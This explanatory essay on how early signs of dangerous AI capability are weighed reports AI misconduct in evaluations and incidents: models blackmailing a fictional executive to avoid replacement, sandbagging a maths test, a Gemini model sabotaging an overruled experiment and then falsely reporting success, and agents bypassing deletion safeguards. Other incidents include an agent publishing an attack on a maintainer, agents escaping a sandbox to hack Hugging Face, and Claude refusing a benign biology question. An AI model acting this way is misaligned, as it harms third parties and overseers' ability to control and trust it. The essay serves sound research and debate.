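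Zhang and colleagues addressed that question by testing people instead of models alone. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight tests, and better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. AI gave no advantage on the eighth test, a virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, perhaps because finding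 that paper would otherwise have been a large part of the difficulty.

On many of the tests, an AI model working alone beat the novices who were using one. The novices were therefore not using the models to their full ability, and a more skilful user could have done better. Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. However, all the tasks took place on a computer, and making a virus also requires someone to handle cells and liquids correctly for weeks.

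### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial was the largest attempt to measure how much AI helps with hands-on work. Three core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of beginners with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The organisers randomly assigned them to an AI group or an internet-only group, and everyone attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

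The organisers gave everyone safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, but no instruction in biology. They told participants what to achieve, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, but not how. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

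The overall result was negative, but participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62.5 per cent. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although it is only one of many comparisons in the study. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

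Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate with some caution.

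The trial resembles the invented test with poor elicitation. The organisers planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The result changed forecasters' views only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, before and after revealing the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. Even that result would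 have raised the median only to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters evidently thought that causing an outbreak requires much more than finishing these tasks.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

Many people see the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this view, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models will make little difference to beginners.

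A later study of the participants' notebooks and conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice also held them back. It looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces from a collection. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to make the right product, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the obstacle.

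But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Others had the right pieces but chose an unsuitable method. Only 29 people began the hands-on step with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, choosing the pieces is a matter of reading sequences, which a computer can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better.

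*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against relying on inexperience for security at all, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already concluded that models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't settle that claim either, because its participants were beginners working fixed hours on separate tasks, and it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

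Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but the results would again be out of date by the time they appeared. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026 and the study of the notebooks followed in November. METR counted four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

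METR's post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check whether the quick tests used in between are still a good guide. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial occupied four people for more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. The post says the plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back if the next trial goes badly.

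### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to keep it from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the company said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic added classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It also tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

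The decision followed from Anthropic's policy, which required the stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under an ordinary threshold, a company acts once it has evidence that a model has crossed it. Anthropic had been able to show that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but it had warned that later models might be different. Such a policy can work with tests that can only rule danger out, because the company must apply the stricter safeguards whenever the tests fail to do so.

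OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, the first model it had treated this way, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reported that in June the company had already rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient.

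These decisions were sensible given the evidence, and they show that a company can act on an arguable sign, which Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to expect. But they were poor signals to everyone else, because rivals and governments have much less reason to act when a company says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability than when it says it has found one.

Anthropic itself drew this conclusion in February 2026, when it announced a rewritten version of its policy. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company had hoped that reaching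 a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments, but it said its uncertainty made for a weak public case.

### Where to set the bar

No test perfectly separates dangerous models from harmless ones, so someone has to decide which mistake to make more often. Suppose the company in the invented example raises the score that counts as a positive, so that the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the others. A model that tests positive now has a 57 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 25 per cent. But the test now misses 40 of every 100 dangerous models instead of 10, and a model that tests negative has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 1.6 per cent.

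The company must also decide how high the chance of danger has to be before it adds safeguards. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, M the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and F the cost of having them if it hasn't. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, put another way, when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the company should act whenever p is above about 5 per cent. The table applies this to the original invented test, for three views of how costly a miss is.

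| Test result | Chance of danger | Act if a miss costs 2 times as much? | 20 times? | 100 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative, poor elicitation | 7% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative, good elicitation | 1.6% | No | No | Yes |

The test affects the decision only in the middle case. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards whatever the result, and someone who thinks it is only twice as bad should never add them on this evidence. So people who agree about what a test shows can still disagree about what to do. Good elicitation also matters a great deal in the middle case, because a negative result justifies leaving the safeguards off only if the testers have tried hard enough to draw out the capability.

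If a company misses a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack, few of whom will have had any say in the decision. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to demand too much evidence before treating a model as dangerous. With a false alarm, the company loses some customers and computing power, but the added safeguards also block harmless questions from researchers.

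*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models how a chemical breaks open human cells in patients' samples, a step that helps laboratories detect microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An older Claude model and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. Quick scored the best open-weight answers at 85 per cent, and one of them cost five cents. This was a single question, but according to the blog post, many researchers meet such refusals.

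If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, safeguards on Claude prevent less harm, so M is smaller than it looks. Safeguards still prevent a good deal of harm where the most capable models are well ahead of the open ones on the dangerous steps.

Companies can also make false alarms less harmful. In *Risky Business*, NTI, which works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but asked how the company would vet qualified researchers and give them access. METR's post recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because developers can then use customer feedback to reduce mistaken refusals. In May 2025, Anthropic gave a similar reason for acting early. Each such improvement lowers F, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

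## Why are early signs of dangerous skills dismissed, and when is dismissal right?

A company can sensibly add safeguards on weak evidence, but other people will follow only if they think the evidence means something, and often they don't. Some worry privately but keep quiet because everyone else looks calm, a pattern called pluralistic ignorance. Others sincerely think the sign is worthless, perhaps because they believe that the feat was easier than it looked, that the testers rigged the test or that the person giving the warning stands to gain. They may also have grown used to such signs, or remember that the last warning came to nothing. It is often reasonable to doubt a single sign for these reasons, but people whom no result would convince are dismissing the signs by reflex.

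### When a feat stops counting

AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts. Yudkowsky defended the practice in his 2017 essay, even though he wanted people to worry more about AI. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, or whether there is a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

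Suppose everyone thinks that each of ten tasks requires a skill level of 100. They are right on average, but the true levels are 55, 65, 75 and so on up to 145. Machines first succeed at one of the tasks when they reach 55. It would be right to conclude that the task was easier than it looked, but someone who trusts the original estimate will think that machines have reached 100, nearly double their true level.

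Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected that such a win would require progress towards general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought it mostly showed that chess was easier than they had thought, because Deep Blue's methods were hard to apply to anything else. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, relied on fairly general learning techniques, so he concluded that those techniques would achieve more than he had expected.

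This reason for discounting a feat weakens as successes accumulate. Once machines can do eight of the ten tasks, they have reached 125, and someone who still dismisses each success is underestimating them. The discount should also be smaller when a single model does many different tasks, since it is unlikely to have found a separate shortcut for each.

With dangerous skills, whether a feat tested the skill that causes harm often matters more than whether it took intelligence, because a simple trick can still do harm. For example, when o3 matched the best team of virologists, a sceptic could reply that answering questions is not laboratory work. The later trial with beginners gave that reply some support.

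### "The test was contrived"

Sceptics have made their most detailed case against tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users don't share. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that five leading models were capable of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. In one, the testers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then read that its developers wanted something different, and that it could keep pursuing its original goal by, for example, disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did this. In another test, the testers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, but that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It then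 did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

A more famous result followed in June 2025 in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm, along with a goal such as serving American interests. Each model then read that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the standard prompt, but did in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to the prompt. No model misbehaved when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals.

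The researchers had made the honest options look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the result because of the design. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result".

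Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, made a more careful criticism, comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

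A scheming test can prompt a model in a similar way. If testers tell a model to pursue one goal at all costs and then give it a reason to do something else, it may waver between the conflicting instructions without any hidden purpose. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. They also object to treating possible mistakes as trickery, as when a study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. They ask for control conditions, counts of how often a behaviour occurs and a clear theory of what would be evidence of scheming, but they don't argue that AI systems can't scheme.

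The criticism is right about what these tests can measure. The number of real cases to expect is roughly

N × q × r

where N is the number of times people use such models, q is the share of those uses that resemble the test, and r is the rate of misbehaviour when they do. The blackmail test measured only r. With r at 0.96 and a billion uses, there would be 960 cases if one use in a million resembled the test, and about one case if one in a billion did. Searching through prompts until one works gives no information about q. But it can show that safety training has not removed a behaviour, which was Anthropic's main point. Sacks's objection would be stronger if Anthropic had claimed that blackmail was common. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards extreme action. Testers could then compare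 their invented prompts with the ones businesses really use.

Some later tests addressed more of this criticism. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment and its human colleagues had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run it overwrote with zeros a file that the experiment depended on, then reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. One other model hid an unauthorised action once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs.

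So the scenario did not force every model to deceive. But the researchers had refined it partly by trying it on Gemini, so the comparison between models isn't entirely fair. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether its suspicion affected its behavior.

### Similar behaviour outside tests

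In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, the operator claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared.

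If that is true, the agent tried to coerce someone without anyone telling it to, much as in the blackmail test. But the attack was public, and the agent was not trying to avoid being shut down. The operator also had an obvious reason to deny responsibility.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases systematically. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, mostly as screenshots or links. They found 698 incidents related to scheming, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files, and people lost important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain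 much of the rest. The definition was also broad enough to include incidents in which an AI system disobeyed openly.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the cases, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two anonymously from companies. METR believes that most of the public cases happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent went beyond its task and was deceptive to some degree. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all.

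AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a July 2026 hacking evaluation acted against real people and organisations. A programmer's blog post (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 instances in 122 attempts, none of which did any known harm. Scientific American noted that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off safety filters, and that some prompts were faulty. Yet some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

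Agents have deceived people or overstepped their instructions outside staged tests, so predictions that they would do so only in such tests were wrong. The evidence for sustained, strategic scheming is much weaker.

### Who gains from the warning?

Developers attract attention when they call their products dangerous, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work hard for others to check.

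OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This more likely means that the danger was small than that the delay had prevented harm, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, and the official release passed quietly. OpenAI had been less certain than the headlines suggested, and had described the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication. Still, many people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, and some suspected the same of Mythos Preview in 2026.

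A motive for giving a warning makes it weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. The rule for updating odds in the previous section can be used to calculate how much weaker. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If its developer would announce a danger 90 per cent of the time when there was one and 60 per cent of the time when there wasn't, an announcement raises the chance only to 14 per cent. Now suppose that the developer has to withhold a product that customers want to buy if it announces a danger. If it would then give a warning only 10 per cent of the time when there was no danger, but still 90 per cent of the time when there was, an announcement raises the chance to 50 per cent.

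It therefore helps to ask what the person giving the warning lost by doing so. OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2, since it was not selling the model. People who play down danger can have motives too, such as a wish to avoid regulation. Money doesn't have to be involved, either. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that researchers who sincerely fear AI may be too quick to see scheming in an ambiguous result.

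### Getting used to it

People can also stop noticing a sign because they have seen it before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of a shuttle's booster rockets, damage that the design did not allow for. They investigated, decided the seal had enough margin and kept flying. When they found more erosion on later flights, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and argued that it happened without anyone breaking the rules.

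Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle's record seemed reassuring because all 24 flights had returned safely. But if each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38 per cent (0.96²⁴). The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers warned that cold might stop the seals from working, and discussed earlier flights on which seals had been damaged. Those flights alone showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The official inquiry later included the undamaged flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

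Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people get used to unusual weather. They analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted tweets about the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that county and time of year. In cold weather, people commented more when it was colder than usual. But once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer commented on it more than usual. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

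The team also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather was affecting people as much as before, even though they had stopped remarking on it. The results for hot weather were similar but less precise. The study measured what people mentioned, which may differ from what they believe about the climate.

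A moving baseline can completely hide a steady trend. If temperatures rise by the same amount each year and people compare each year with the weather five years earlier, they always notice five years' worth of warming, however much the total has grown. Similarly, if the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, someone who compares each new model with one from a year earlier always sees an eightfold improvement and may come to consider that normal.

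People may also be getting used to cheating by AI agents. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and put only the most interesting cases in its collection. That is a sensible way to compile a catalogue, but anyone who compares next year's agents with this year's may see nothing new. People can also stop talking about a problem because they have dealt with it, for example by checking agents' work more carefully. To tell whether a problem has been dealt with or has only become familiar, someone has to keep measuring the harm after people stop talking about it.

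### Crying wolf

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a good test of whether people stop heeding warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, other things being equal. They also concluded that forecasters could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, because the harm from the extra false alarms would roughly cancel out the benefit.

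In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response, rather than observing whether they took shelter. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other protective action. Yet they did not seem to know that their county had more false alarms. About 65 per cent of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although the true ratio in most areas was over 50 per cent.

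Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. However, the average ratio in these counties was about 87 per cent, and for roughly 30 per cent of respondents it was 100 per cent. With so many counties near the maximum, the surveys may have had little chance of detecting an effect.

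False alarms probably do some harm, but people don't stop listening after a few of them. Tornado warnings are also easier to check than warnings about AI, because the public can usually see within hours whether a storm has arrived. A warning that a model might help someone make a weapon can remain unresolved for years, and in the meantime one side can count it as a success and the other as a failure.

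### When doubt is justified

Doubt is most clearly justified when the danger is rare and the search for it is wide, because even a low error rate can then account for many of the reported cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts. If their method had wrongly counted two of every thousand harmless transcripts as incidents, it would have produced about 370 false incidents, more than half of their total. There is no evidence that the error rate was that high, and a constant error rate would not easily explain a 4.9-fold rise.

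Past warnings that didn't come true also count against a new one, but how much depends on the probabilities people gave. Suppose someone gives five separate warnings, each with a stated chance of 10 per cent, and none comes true. Even if all five estimates were correct, this would happen 59 per cent of the time, so it gives people little reason to ignore the next warning. If the stated chances had been 80 per cent, five failures in a row would happen only about 3 times in 10,000, and people could reasonably ignore the next warning. Headlines often make tentative warnings sound confident, as they did with GPT-2.

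The third good reason for doubt is the risk of acting too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, a commentary on the report, adds that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible.

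The previous section's decision rule can be extended to include waiting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that precautions would prevent harm 20 times as large as their cost if it is. Without the option of waiting, acting is clearly worthwhile, since any chance above about 5 per cent is enough. Now suppose that a year's research would settle the question. If F is the cost of unnecessary precautions, acting now wastes 0.9F on average. Waiting costs

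0.1 × 20F × s = 2sF

where s is the share of the harm that would occur during that year. Waiting is better if s is below 45 per cent. A person can therefore take the danger seriously and still be right to want more evidence first.

Two things can reverse this conclusion. If governments can cancel the precautions after a year, having spent only a tenth as much, waiting is better only if s is below 4.5 per cent. This favours measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as requiring companies to report incidents. If the year's research is inconclusive, as the laboratory trial in biology was, governments have accepted a year of risk and face the same decision again.

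### What would change the doubter's mind?

The best way to tell a sound doubt from a reflexive one is to check whether the doubter said, before seeing the evidence, what result they would accept as a sign of danger. At Yudkowsky's conference, one panellist named a result that anyone could check, saying that no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas within two years. Summerfield and colleagues also said in advance what better evidence would look like, and Lynch and colleagues later supplied some of it by comparing models and counting how often each one hid its actions. Someone who shares Summerfield's doubts should now take Gemini's covert sabotage more seriously than a single anecdote, while still asking how often such a situation would arise in real use.

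The Rathbun case is harder to judge. Someone who doubted in 2025 that agents would try to coerce people in real use could reasonably say that the anonymous operator's account is not enough evidence. But they should also say what evidence would be enough, such as complete logs showing that nobody had asked for the attack, because if they can't name any, nothing about the case could have changed their mind.

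Another way to test an objection is to ask whether the doubter would also raise it against good news. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Someone who rejected those tests as artificial when models failed them should not be reassured when newer models pass. The objection "they would say that" applies to every warning a developer could give, so it can't help anyone tell true warnings from false ones.

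People who give warnings should also say what evidence would make them withdraw those warnings. OpenAI did this reasonably well with GPT-2, because it looked for misuse at each stage of the release and released the full model when it found little. Doubters also need to say what they would do if they turned out to be wrong. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a sign means nothing can still support an easy precaution, and those who refuse even that may be objecting to the precaution more than to the evidence.

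## Did the incidents of 2026 work as an alarm?

A real accident may be harder to dismiss than a test result. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news spread within days, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies soon called for preparations to slow AI development. This was the closest thing to a fire alarm that AI has had. But people disagreed about what to do, and the changes that followed have probably slowed AI progress very little.

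### Would a limited disaster bring action?

Early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots, because AI systems would seem fine until one caused a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others. A system with such uneven abilities may fail in public before it can cause a disaster.

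Some people expect such a failure to bring action because institutions respond to shocks more than to forecasts. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew Soviet science was advancing, but by 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. But the United States was responding by competing harder, and an accident that shows how powerful AI has become could likewise persuade governments to build it faster.

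Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, doubted that governments would respond well. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) treats COVID-19 as a practice run. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments kept funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought little stood in the way of a ban except a few researchers who found the work interesting. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments did not ban this research after a real disaster, they would not manage the harder problem of AI risk.

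Readers replied that COVID-19 was only one case, and that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before the Y2K computer bug, and to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One reader thought the response depends on details such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally and whether a remedy is ready. Another suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down even if no law changed. Soares's main example has also weakened since, because the US government did respond, though slowly, by suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. But a response that takes five years would be little use against AI hacking skills that double every few months.

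An event also has to persuade people that it was a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so some people can see a warning shot where others see a minor bug. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a persuasive warning shot would have to show both impressive skill and behaviour that is hard to explain unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers do not want.

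### A first trial in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its successor model GPT-4 the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

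No leading laboratory paused. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and founded the institute now called AISI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was still about 50 per cent in 2025, although the models had become far more capable. The extinction statement made it public that the industry's leaders took the danger seriously, but it did not propose any specific action.

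Some observers did treat ChatGPT as a warning. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer recalls being convinced as soon as a computer could talk, but only because they had spent years working out what that would imply, which most people had not done.

The 2023 letter may also have come too early. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it did. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers during a pause. A pause could still have given governments time to write laws, and Amodei now counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down.

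### What happened in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Many copies of the models, or agents, worked on separate tasks, and most of those involved ran on a research model that the company never planned to release. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or access to the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took passwords and some private data.

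OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 that had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The known damage was small. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

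Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they linked the agents to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders of the security response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They blocked some of the agents' routes, and testing resumed. The first sign came early enough, but it never reached the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security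 team more than a day before the break-in.

In its 26 August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The Fortune article *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had used the phrase the day after OpenAI first disclosed the incident.

### Lost control, cheating or poor security?

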